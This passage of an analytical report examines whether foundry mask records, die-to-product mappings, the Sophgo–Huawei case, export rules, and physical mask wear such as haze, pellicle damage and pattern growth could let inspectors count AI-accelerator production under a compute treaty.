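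Yet Epoch found the H20s without a fab record. Nvidia, as a listed company, had reported a $1.9 billion write-down, and Epoch divided it by the estimated cost of making one chip. Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to count because outside partners manage their production and the unsold chips don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets. Epoch had to extrapolate, and its estimate for Google's TPUs in the first quarter of 2026 runs from 261,000 to 628,000. But TSMC must bill somebody for every wafer, so an inspector could learn as much from its invoices as from its mask logs, and the invoices would be simpler to read.

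The stronger reason to want mask records is to check the chip list. Suppose a fab prints 10,000 accelerator wafers and leaves 4,000 of them out of its archive of chip numbers. The archive would show 6,000 wafers with a normal yield, and a published root would confirm that nobody had changed it since. Gaps in the lot numbers might not reveal the omission if the fab numbers the lots for all its products in one sequence, because the missing lots could be phone processors. But the exposure log would show that the accelerator's masks had printed 10,000 wafers.

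The same company would hold both records, and someone able to drop 4,000 wafers from one could drop them from the other. Cankaya's commitment could make this harder if the fab also applied it to the exposure log, with a new root every day. Wafers get their chip numbers only at wafer test, after all the printing is done, so a fab that waited until then to decide which wafers to hide would already have committed to their exposures. But if the fab had planned the deception from the start, the two records would agree, and only evidence from outside its database could contradict them.

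### A state that makes its own chips

All the substitutes for mask records work best for a company like TSMC, which makes chips for outside customers and publishes its accounts, and worst when a government controls the designer, the fab and the data centre. An invoice between two organisations that answer to the same government isn't independent evidence, and the assumption that a secret project bought its chips through traceable channels fails if the state made them itself. Cankaya considers pressure on the chipmaker contrived in TSMC's case, but a government that controls the fab would only have to give an instruction.

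The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that consolidating chips in declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for them. It says this concern is most acute between major powers, as the United States and China would each need to know that the other had declared everything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how those two countries would check each other's enforcement.

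Huawei's AI chips show how poor the outside evidence can be. For 2025, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch suspects that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain some of the gap, because the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which reportedly reached Huawei, were made elsewhere. A count of the accelerator wafers printed in Chinese fabs would separate Chinese-made dies from TSMC's. Sales figures and counts of finished chips would not do this without the identifiers.

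Even a crude count would be useful when the gap between declared and suspected production is this wide. Suppose a state declares 200,000 accelerators, each with one die the size of the H100's, and outsiders suspect 800,000. At 64 complete dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield, making the declared number would take about 4,500 wafers, and making the suspected number would take about 17,900. At 80 exposures per wafer, that is about 360,000 exposures per layer against 1.4 million. A method that could be wrong by 50 percent in either direction would still distinguish the two. It would not help check Nvidia's output, which Epoch can already estimate more accurately from public documents.

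The state could admit to the 17,900 wafers but claim that only 17.5 percent of the dies worked, which would bring the total back to 200,000. This would look suspicious, since Epoch gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent for logic dies on advanced processes. But a fab still learning a difficult process might really do that badly, so inspectors would have to watch wafer tests or see the scrapped dies to check the claim. And if the state had made a second, undeclared set of masks, a count from the declared set would still come out at the expected 4,500 wafers.

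## Does one mask set correspond to one AI accelerator?

The calculations so far have assumed that an inspector knows which masks belong to an accelerator, and that everything printed with them ends up in accelerators. Neither is always true. Identifying a chip can mean identifying the pattern on the silicon, the company that ordered it, or the product eventually sold. A mask set is excellent evidence of the pattern. It is weaker evidence of the customer, because the order shows only the name the customer gave, and often no evidence of the product.

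Whether the pattern, the customer or the product matters depends on the agreement. A list of authorised designs concerns patterns, a ban on supplying a particular company concerns customers, and a cap on computing power concerns products.

### One die, several accelerators

Nvidia uses one processor die, the GH100, in four accelerators: the H100, H200, H800 and H20. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 in response to American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives calls the H800 a degraded version of the H100 that Nvidia developed to stay within those limits. The A800 was the equivalent version of the older A100.

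Nvidia didn't need a new die for either. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the company could keep shipping large volumes to China without spending years on new designs. Its disclosed sales there exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, though that figure includes chips that few customers used for AI. A mask log from those months would have combined H100 and H800 dies in a single total.

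The H20 is a more extreme case. American rules measure a chip's "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800. An H20 does about 148 trillion, for a score of about 2,400. From October 2023 the main threshold was 4,800, so the same die could score more than three times the limit or about half of it, depending on what Nvidia did to it after the last exposure. A million GH100 dies could total 15.8 billion points or 2.4 billion, and mask evidence would not narrow that range.

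Manufacturers have an innocent reason to sell dies with parts switched off. The full GH100 has 144 processing blocks, of which the fastest H100 uses 132, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. Manufacturers usually disable blocks permanently by blowing fuses after wafer test. Software limits are easier to undo. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction.

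An agreement could avoid the problem by counting every die at the full performance of its design. Mask records would support that rule well, and the rule would also cover the risk that somebody later unlocks a restricted chip. Nvidia would object, with some justification, that the buyer of an H20 gets less than a sixth of the performance of an H100. The alternative is to test finished products. A January 2026 US rule, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the performance of an H200 before Nvidia can export it to China.

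### Dies that also go into graphics cards

A very large die isn't necessarily an AI chip. Nvidia's AD102, at about 609 square millimetres, is so large that only one fits in an exposure field. Nvidia sells it in the GeForce RTX 4090 for gamers, the RTX 6000 Ada for workstations and the L40S for data centres. Nvidia also sells its successor, the GB202, in the RTX 5090 and in professional cards for workstations and servers.

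Inspectors who counted accelerators by memory and packaging would miss these cards, which use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and don't need CoWoS. Inspectors using mask logs would count all of them, but could not tell the gaming cards from the server cards without following the dies to the factories that mount them on circuit boards or looking at the sales records.

Regulators have also had trouble separating gaming chips from AI accelerators. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but the October 2023 rules restricted it because its total processing performance is about 5,300. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China, which uses the same die with fewer active cores and scores about 4,700.

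A sensible declaration would therefore list the AD102 as a die and state how many dies went into each product. The mask log could confirm the total, but the split between products would need separate evidence.

### Several mask sets for one accelerator

Conversely, one accelerator may depend on several mask sets, often at different companies. An H100 package contains the processor die, HBM stacks that each sit on a control die, and the silicon base that the processor and stacks share. The processor, memory, control dies and base all require different masks. Nvidia's count of 89 masks for the H100 presumably covers only the processor die. The memory masks belong to the memory manufacturer, and the same stacks can go into any accelerator that uses that generation of memory.

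AMD's MI300 family takes this much further. The MI300X accelerator has eight compute chiplets (small dies that work together in one package) on top of four base dies. The MI300A has six of the same compute chiplets and three processor chiplets on the same kind of base. The processor chiplets use the Zen 4 design that AMD also uses in its server processors. AMD makes the base die in two mirror-image versions, each with its own masks. AMD also makes a chip for Microsoft's cloud that reportedly has only processor chiplets on the same kind of base, so even the base die doesn't prove that a product is an accelerator.

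Several mask sets can be more informative than one, however. Suppose that a year's records, after correction for yield, show 760,000 compute chiplets and 400,000 base dies, and that AMD used them all in the two accelerators. If x is the number of MI300Xs and a the number of MI300As, then:

8x + 6a = 760,000

4x + 4a = 400,000

The number of base dies gives a total of 100,000 packages, but working out that 80,000 are MI300Xs and 20,000 are MI300As requires the number of compute chiplets as well.

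The method is very sensitive to yield. If the inspector overestimates the number of good compute chiplets by 5 percent, the same equations give 99,000 MI300Xs and only 1,000 MI300As. The total is still right, because it depends only on the base dies. Unused stock would cause similar errors. The counts are therefore a good check on how many accelerators AMD made, but a poor check on the split between models unless inspectors also have the yield data.

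Other accelerators use several copies of one die. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has two identical dies, so an inspector has to halve the die count to get the number of accelerators. Nvidia reportedly also planned a version for China, the B30A, with one die. The American company Cerebras prints 84 identical fields on a wafer and, instead of cutting them apart, joins them with wires that cross the gaps between them. It sells the result as a single processor, so the number of good wafers equals the number of accelerators.

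### Revisions and shared masks

When designers revise a chip during production, they save money by keeping the masks for the transistors and replacing only a few of the masks for the wiring. Nvidia made a similar change to Blackwell in 2024, telling investors that it had changed the mask to improve yield. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that no functional change had been necessary. After such a revision, the customer gets the same product from a slightly different mask set.

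A revision can also look like fraud. Suppose a fab prints 10,000 wafers of an accelerator with 89 masks, and the designer replaces 12 of the wiring masks after 6,000 wafers. The 77 unchanged masks will each have printed 10,000 wafers, the 12 old wiring masks 6,000, and their replacements 4,000. An inspector with only the original list of masks would see the count drop from 10,000 to 6,000 at the revised layers, as it would if the fab had altered part of its log. Adding each replacement's count to that of the mask it replaced brings the total for that layer back to 10,000.

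This helps the inspector if a fab tries to hide production by using an undeclared set of wiring masks. The transistor mask records would still show all 10,000 wafers, and the fab would have to explain where 4,000 of them went. It might say it had stored them half-finished while waiting for a revision, as fabs do, but the inspector could then count them.

Foundries, the companies that make chips for outside designers, run shuttle services (TSMC's is called CyberShuttle) in which several customers put their designs side by side on one mask set and divide the cost. Customers mostly use these for prototypes. A die as big as the H100's leaves no room for another design, but an accelerator chiplet of about 115 square millimetres, like AMD's, would easily fit alongside others. The log for a shared mask covers several designs. Shuttles are poorly suited to volume production because most of each wafer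 carries other customers' designs, so shuttle runs matter mainly for detecting that someone is developing an accelerator.

A small customer can also save money by putting several layers of its own design on one plate. If four layers share a plate, each can fill only a quarter of the field, so the scanner needs about four times as many exposures to cover the wafer with each layer. Over all four layers, the plate is exposed about 1,280 times per wafer instead of 80, and someone who divided its total exposures by 80 would overstate output sixteenfold. The fab's job file shows which part of the plate the scanner used each time, so this error is a risk only for an inspector who has nothing but the exposure count.

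### The Sophgo order

All of these cases involve an honest customer. The Sophgo case, in which the named customer was Sophgo but the chips were apparently for Huawei, is the closest to a real test of whether a foundry's records can show who is getting AI chips.

According to CSIS, Huawei had planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI accelerator in 2020, but the United States tightened its restrictions that year and cut the company off. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Sophgo, a separate company, was not on the American restricted list when it ordered an AI chip from TSMC. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* describes Sophgo as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain, a Chinese firm best known for Bitcoin mining machines.

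In October 2024 the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo (republished in Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and said it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it.

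The American government evidently didn't accept this. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or better to China if they could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China statement about a letter from its chairman, calls Sophgo a Huawei front company that obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites a *New York Times* report in which an unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged only that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

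Estimates of how many there were vary a good deal:

- Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies, all now in Huawei's hands.
- Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number at nearly 3 million.
- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, say more than 2.9 million.

At 64 to 80 complete dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield, 2.9 million working dies would take roughly 52,000 to 65,000 wafers, and the mask records for every layer of the design would show that many wafers exposed. TSMC must know the true figure to within a few wafers, so its mask records could settle this question at once.

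Even an exact die count wouldn't give the number of accelerators, because the 910B contains one of these dies and the newer 910C contains two. Huawei could make up to 2.9 million accelerators if it put all 2.9 million dies into 910Bs, or up to 1.45 million if it put them all into 910Cs. Packaging losses would reduce the 910C figure further, since industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived the process. Of the 805,000 Ascend units that Patel and colleagues projected for 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, or about 1.8 dies per unit overall if the rest were 910Bs.

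Those totals also mix dies from two manufacturers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Ascend dies as well, and each foundry needs its own masks because each has its own process. Two Ascend processors with the same model name can therefore come from two mask sets in two jurisdictions. A year after TSMC had stopped shipping, TechInsights examined several samples of the 910C and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), concluded that TSMC had made their dies. Patel and colleagues think this stockpile carried Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its output.

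It is unclear whether TSMC was ever penalized for the mistake, since no penalty or ruling against it seems to have become public by late 2026. In April 2025 Reuters reported, from two anonymous sources, that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a billion-dollar penalty implies that the chips were worth at least $500 million. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but its only source was the April report, which described a possible fine. Senator Elizabeth Warren relied on the same report in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

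### Why the foundry missed it

TSMC had the design file, the masks and a count of the wafers, which are all the records an inspector would want, but these did not lead to the alarm. It was raised by a company in Ottawa that had one Huawei processor and no access to TSMC's records.

The records correctly described an order from Sophgo. A mask log does not identify the company a customer is ordering for. Ordering through another company is sometimes legitimate, as when Google has Broadcom manage production of its TPUs, but the records for a front company look much the same.

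Heim argues, though, that because the design was plainly for AI, TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, given the risk that the chips would reach Huawei. If he is right, TSMC had the evidence it needed in the design file in 2023 and failed to act on it. Better mask records would not have helped, but an outside inspector who could see the design file might have.

### Matching a die to a layout

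To examine an accelerator, a laboratory removes the package, strips the die layer by layer, and photographs each layer under a microscope. The spacing of the transistors and wires is characteristic of a manufacturer's process, so an experienced laboratory can often name the foundry from the photographs alone. Naming the customer requires comparing the photographs with design files, which only the foundry and its customer hold. In the Sophgo case, TechInsights supplied the die, and presumably TSMC or the investigators matched it to the order.

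Starting from the die, TSMC could find the order directly in its archive, but nothing in the archive connected that order to Huawei. An inspector who collected chips from data centres and brought them to the foundry could use mask records to find out who ordered each design and how many wafers the fab printed. This seems to me a better use for the records than searching the order book for suspicious customers. But the inspector needs a sample, which might never leave a secret data centre, and the sample arrives late. By the time TechInsights opened the 910B, Huawei had enough dies for more than a year of production.

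TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910, launched in 2019, and might have done better if it had compared Sophgo's order with its own records of Huawei's earlier chips. An exact comparison, such as matching cryptographic fingerprints, would almost certainly have failed, because the two sets of masks would have had few or no individual shapes in common. The compute die of the Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres, while analysts put the 910B's at about 665. TSMC also printed some layers of the older chip with EUV. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so Huawei needed a 910B design that DUV scanners could print, and the version it sent to TSMC was probably a DUV design too.

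A looser comparison, in which software looked for similarities in the general plan of the chip, might have worked. Huawei's engineers probably kept features such as how the processing cores repeat, where the on-chip memory sits and how many memory interfaces line the edges. But unrelated designers buy many of the same ready-made blocks, especially memory interfaces, so the software would raise false alarms, and a careful front company could rearrange the plan. TSMC would also be using one customer's confidential design to investigate another. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a comparison can distinguish a disguised Ascend from a legitimate competitor's chip.

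A 910B made by SMIC would have been a better reference, if Huawei was already selling one when Sophgo placed its order. That chip belonged to the same generation as the one TSMC was printing, so their overall layouts should have been much closer. Laboratories could photograph every new accelerator as it came on the market, and foundries could check incoming orders against the photographs. This would be fairly cheap, but it could not catch a design that the foundry was the first to manufacture, because there would be no earlier chip to compare.

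### What regulators ask for instead

The United States responded to the Sophgo affair by regulating customers. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they have carried out certain checks. The rule puts the burden of proof on the foundry and the designer, and does not require anyone to compare layouts.

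The rule soon ran into legal trouble. As Warren's letter explains, it relied on licence requirements in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. She argued that foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, made a similar complaint in his 2026 letter, although he thought that many companies were treating the licence requirement as still in force. (Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei went on using shell companies at TSMC, for network switches and for a 5 nm server processor, but they offer this as a belief.)

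The government replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that the rule narrows the ways a foundry can show that a chip from any other designer is not restricted. Without an attestation from an approved designer, a foundry "must presume" that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is restricted if it meets certain transistor-count criteria, according to the rule's text as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

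Transistor count is one of the few product features a foundry can read directly from the design file, but it separates accelerators from other chips poorly. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* interprets the new rule to mean that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer automatically cleared. It cites a report that TSMC was holding up several shipments while it reviewed its customers, and a source who expected delays for smartphone and car chips. TSMC hasn't confirmed this.

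If the report is accurate, it shows what happens when the authorities can't easily tell harmless chips from restricted ones. An inspector with the full design file could tell them apart more reliably than by counting transistors, because large arrays of arithmetic units and wide memory interfaces are easy to recognise. The inspector would then know whether a design could serve as an AI accelerator, but not who the chip was for, which was the difficulty with Sophgo.

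### How specific a mask set is

The table assumes that the mask sets are complete and the logs have not been falsified. "Specific" means that an inspector could name the finished product from the mask set alone.

| Chip type | Example | How specific | What the inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale processor | Cerebras | Very | The number of good wafers |
| Large accelerator die | GH100 | To a family of accelerators | The split between H100, H200, H800 and H20 |
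| Accelerator die used singly or in pairs | Ascend 910B die | To a family of accelerators | The number of dies in each package, and any output from a second foundry |
| Accelerator chiplet | AMD's compute chiplet | To a family of accelerators | Counts of the other dies in the package, and accurate yields |
| Large graphics die | AD102 | To a family that includes gaming cards | Sales records or counts at the circuit-board factories |
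| Shared base die | The MI300 base | Weakly | The kind of chiplets on top |
| Processor chiplet | Zen 4 | Hardly at all | Packaging records, since most go into ordinary servers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks for any recent accelerator | To accelerators in general, but not to a model | The memory manufacturer's deliveries |
| Shuttle mask | Several customers' prototypes | Not to any one product | The layout of the plate and the list of customers |

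## Can haze and pellicle changes at 193 nm count the wafers printed?

Physical changes in a mask would be harder for a fab to falsify than its exposure log. Light at 193 nm makes haze grow on masks, ages their pellicles and slowly thickens the pattern on many masks. All three effects tend to increase with use. Haze is the best known but the least useful for counting wafers. Pattern thickening probably gives a better count, though a rough one.

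### How much light a mask receives

All these changes depend on dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre. Engineers usually quote the dose at the wafer, but the mask receives much less. Because of the fourfold reduction, the light from 16 square centimetres of mask lands on one square centimetre of wafer. If the resist needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), each exposure puts about 1.9 mJ/cm² through the mask. For the earlier example of 10,000 accelerator wafers at 80 exposures each, the total is:

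30 ÷ 16 × 80 × 10,000 = 1,500,000 mJ/cm², or 1.5 kilojoules per square centimetre (kJ/cm²)

This works out at 0.15 joules per square centimetre for each wafer. The true figure is higher, because the lenses between the mask and the wafer absorb some of the light. *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks* (Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues, 2017) equates 10 kJ/cm² with more than 32,000 wafers, or about 0.31 joules per square centimetre for each wafer. That is twice as much, and the difference could come from lens losses, a resist that needs more light, or more fields on each wafer. An inspector could get the resist dose and the field map from the fab's recipe, but would have to ask the scanner's manufacturer about the losses. Without that information, even a perfect measurement of the dose on a mask could give a wafer count that is wrong by a factor of two.

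### How haze forms

Most haze on 193 nm masks is ammonium sulfate, whose ingredients come from cleaning residues, the materials around the mask and the fab's air. Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier (2010), who worked for Entegris, which sells mask pods and air purifiers, explain that these ingredients can sit harmlessly on a mask and become haze only when their molecules move together and form crystals. Light at 193 nm triggers this, although nobody had established exactly how when they wrote. Growth seems to start at a threshold dose, which is lower on a dirtier mask. It then speeds up with further exposure and with humidity.

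Haze can also grow while a mask is in storage. According to research that Kishkovich and colleagues cite, a mask that has already received enough 193 nm light keeps growing haze in the dark. Pods don't seal completely, so sulfur dioxide and moisture leak in from the cleanroom. Kishkovich and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 hours of unprotected storage would let in enough sulfur dioxide to reach the threshold, even if the mask had arrived perfectly clean. One mask could therefore have haze and another none after printing the same number of wafers, because the first spent six weeks in unprotected storage.

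Reducing one cause of haze has sometimes produced another. Solid State Technology's *Organic growth on pattern side of reticles* (2005) describes three masks examined after mask makers had reduced the sulfate on their plates. Engineers at the inspection company KLA-Tencor and a consultant found high levels of organic contamination on the masks and identified one deposit as cyanuric acid. They thought the most likely sources were residues from cleaning, and gases from the shipping box, the scanner and its mask cassette.

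Some organic haze would mislead an inspector who took haze as a sign of heavy use. Kishkovich and colleagues report that it often appears within ten wafers, as 10,000 or more tiny specks, and disappears permanently after about 10,000 wafers. They say engineers most often blame gases from the pellicle and its glue. A mask covered in these specks is probably nearly new, but a mask without them might be unused or have printed 50,000 wafers.

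Haze also becomes a problem sooner on some masks in a set than on others. A speck half as wide contains an eighth of the material, so Kishkovich and colleagues estimate that haze large enough to print could develop eight times faster on a mask for 32 nm chips than on one for 65 nm chips. For the same reason, haze would probably force a fab to clean the mask for a layer of fine wiring long before the mask for a coarse layer, even if both had printed the same wafers. Masks that let more light through are more prone to haze.

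To count wafers from haze, an inspector would need a curve of haze against exposures. Bhattacharyya, Volk and colleagues (2003) tried to produce one in *Investigation of reticle defect formation at DUV lithography*. They exposed a mask periodically on a 193 nm scanner, related the number of exposures to the growth of defects, and analysed the chemistry of the deposits. They found that use and haze are related on a given mask. But the curve for one mask in one environment can't be applied to another, because residues, humidity and storage all change how fast haze grows.

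### How fabs decide when to inspect

Requalification takes the mask out of production. *Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze* (Zavecz and Kasprowicz, 2007) reports that a direct inspection takes over three hours at 90 nm resolution. Fabs weigh this lost time against the risk of printing the same defect on every wafer. *A reticle quality management strategy in wafer fabs* (Bhattacharyya, Son and colleagues, 2004) models this trade-off statistically, using mask inspections and product data from an advanced fab making DRAM, the main working memory in computers.

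A fab can't simply clean its masks more often to be safe. KLA-Tencor engineers warn in Solid State Technology that repeated cleaning erodes the pattern and changes the width of the printed lines. A case study by Entegris says that the memory manufacturer Inotera lost so much time to cleaning and inspection that it sometimes had to buy duplicate mask sets to meet demand. An inspector at Inotera would have been wrong to take a second set as a sign of extra production.

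The inspection schedule gives a rough wafer count, since five inspections at one every 2,000 wafers imply about 10,000. But a fab could hide wafers by skipping the inspections that went with them, at some risk to its yield.

Zavecz and Kasprowicz propose a cheaper check that doesn't require inspecting the mask. The fab prints a test wafer at a range of doses and focus settings, measures at least nine points in each field, and calculates the dose each point needs to print at the right size. Haze blocks light, so the required dose rises gradually as the mask is used and drops back after cleaning. An inspector could look for the same pattern in a fab's dose settings. But cleaning can also leave haze, which complicates counting wafers this way. In one of their examples, a mask needed an average of 2.6 mJ/cm² more light because of haze left by the cleaning system. The location of the haze can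 help separate the causes. Zavecz and Kasprowicz associate radial patterns with exposure or processing, and patterns along the edges with cleaning.

### How long a well-kept mask stays clean

When fabs first adopted 193 nm light, haze grew quickly. According to Solid State Technology, DuPont Photomasks monitored customers' masks and found significant growth on the glass side after less than 1 kJ of total exposure. If that means 1 kJ/cm², the haze appeared in fewer than 7,000 wafers at 0.15 joules each. A fab with masks like these would have had a haze event during our 10,000-wafer run, and an inspector might have learned something from it.

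Fabs have since learned to keep masks dry, and Tseng, Chiou and colleagues (2009) describe the change at a DRAM factory. After a first round of improvements, the best masks printed 150,000 wafers with no printable haze, and more than 20 masks averaged over 100,000 wafers before cleaning. The factory then switched to pods made of a plastic that gives off less gas, with redesigned nozzles that blow dry gas through them. After that, the best masks printed 300,000 wafers, and the average rose to over 170,000.

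The doses in the study go up to 900 and 1,200 kJ/cm². Dividing 900 kJ/cm² by 150,000 wafers gives 6 J/cm² per wafer, which makes sense only if the factory added up the light reaching the wafer over all its fields. Dividing by 16 gives doses at the mask of about 56 and 75 kJ/cm², still at least fifty times the dose at which DuPont Photomasks saw haze.

Kishkovich and colleagues report similar results from other fabs. They say that some memory fabs print 200,000 to 300,000 wafers between cleans without ammonium sulfate haze on the pattern side, and that logic fabs, which make processors, print over 50,000. Entegris supplied the equipment and so had an interest in reporting good results, but Tseng and colleagues' numbers are in the same range.

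An accelerator is a logic chip, and few accelerators need enough wafers to reach these limits. The earlier estimate was that TSMC used 52,000 to 65,000 wafers to make Sophgo's dies. If TSMC had two copies of each mask, each copy would have printed 26,000 to 32,500 wafers, and TSMC could have completed the order without a haze event. An inspector who found the masks clean would have correctly concluded that TSMC had probably printed fewer than 100,000 wafers with them, but could not have determined whether Sophgo had received 1 million dies or 3 million.

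An inspector might learn more from the whole mask set than from a single mask. Suppose that haze forms on each mask at random, once every 100,000 wafers on average, and that 60 of the masks in a set use 193 nm light. A run of 10,000 wafers would then produce about 6 haze events across the set, and a run of 40,000 about 24. Those totals are easy to tell apart, even though any one mask would have a 90 percent chance of staying clean in the shorter run and a 67 percent chance in the longer one.

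Haze doesn't seem to form at random. If it did, the longest-lasting of 20 masks should last more than three times as long as the average mask. At the DRAM factory, it lasted less than twice as long. That better fits a threshold, where most masks stay clean for a long time and then haze within a fairly narrow range of wafer counts. If the threshold is near 100,000 wafers, the inspector would find almost no haze after either 10,000 or 40,000 wafers. The evidence is thin, since the factory may have cleaned some masks before they hazed, but it suggests that pooling the masks wouldn't help much.

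Nor does finding haze prove heavy use, given that it can come from a bad pod, a poor cleaning or a new pellicle.

### Pellicles also wear out

Light at 193 nm gradually damages the pellicle's membrane, which darkens the image. In 2008 this damage was the leading reason for sending 193 nm masks back to the mask maker, according to an industry survey reported in *Haze and sun for mask symposium* (Levenson, 2008). These returns seem useful to an inspector because the damage comes from exposure and each return creates a dated record at the mask maker, which may be a separate company.

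A new pellicle, however, shows only what has happened since it was fitted, so an inspector would need every old pellicle as well as the current one. An agreement could require fabs to keep their old pellicles, which are small and carry no circuit pattern. The inspector could then measure how much transmission each pellicle had lost, estimate its dose from that loss, and add up the doses.

The number of pellicles a mask has had is a poor guide to the number of wafers it has printed. Eschbach, Coon and colleagues (2005), in *Photomask lifetime issues in ArF lithography*, studied how storage materials, escaping gases and the fab's air, as well as light, affect the life of the pellicle membrane. Fabs also replace pellicles for reasons that have little to do with wear, such as a particle or scratch on the membrane. Cleaning haze off the patterned side of the mask requires removing the pellicle,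 however new it is.

Franklin Kalk, a mask expert at DuPont, told Levenson that removing the old pellicle's glue leaves sulfate on the mask, which helps new haze form. A mask might therefore stay clean for 100,000 wafers with its first pellicle but for far fewer with its second.

### Patterns that thicken with use

Many 193 nm masks use molybdenum silicide, a film of molybdenum, silicon, nitrogen and oxygen, instead of chrome for the dark parts of the pattern. In the common type, called an attenuated phase-shift mask, the film lets through about 6 percent of the light and shifts its wave by half a cycle, which sharpens the edges of the image. When 193 nm light strikes this film in moist air, the sides of the pattern oxidise and swell, so lines get wider and holes get narrower.

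This effect would be useful to an inspector because it happens to the pattern, which the fab can't swap the way it swaps a pellicle, and because cleaning doesn't reverse it. On chrome masks, light also causes oxide to grow, but Dufaye and colleagues say that a standard cleaning at the mask shop removes the oxide and restores the original size.

Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2013), in *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, an IBM patent, gives a formula for the growth:

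G = K × √D, where K = c × Hᵃ

G is the change in feature size, D the dose, H the humidity and c a constant for the film. The exponent a sets how strongly humidity affects G. To find c and a, the patent suggests exposing areas of a test mask to increasingly large doses, repeating this at several humidities, and fitting the formula to the measurements. Inspectors could do the same. Because growth is proportional to the square root of the dose, the film grows quickly at first and then slows, so four times the dose produces twice the growth.

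*Attenuated phase-shift mask with high tolerance for 193-nm radiation damage* (Yamazaki, Gorai and colleagues, 2012) reports growth in proportion to dose, not to its square root. The best evidence comes from Dufaye and colleagues, who work at the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics, the mask maker DNP and KLA-Tencor. They made a test mask with two identical dies from a 40 nm contact-hole layer and exposed part of one on a test bench. The holes had shrunk by about 7 nm after 5 kJ/cm² and by about 11 nm after 10 kJ/cm². Given the first result, square-root growth would produce 9.9 nm at the higher dose and linear growth 14 nm, so the measured shrinkage was between the two, somewhat closer to the square root. The holes in the unexposed die kept their size, and cleaning the mask made no measurable difference.

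Dufaye and colleagues then compared the test mask with masks from the factory. One production mask had changed by 8 nm after about 35,000 wafers. At 0.15 J/cm² per wafer, that is a dose of 5.25 kJ/cm², and the test bench produced a similar change of 7 nm at 5 kJ/cm². The agreement may be partly luck. By their own conversion, 35,000 wafers would be nearly 11 kJ/cm², and they concluded that the bench aged the mask much faster than production did, which they thought differences in the laser pulses might explain. Under an electron microscope, however, the material on the test mask matched that on a production mask that had printed 40,000 wafers.

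The table gives the estimated growth on one mask for several of the wafer counts discussed so far. The estimates are based on 0.15 joules per wafer, a single copy of the mask, and 7 nm of growth at 5 kJ/cm².

| Wafers | Dose (kJ/cm²) | Growth if it follows a square root (nm) | Growth if it follows a straight line (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
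| 17,900 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 35,000 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 65,000 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 13.7 |

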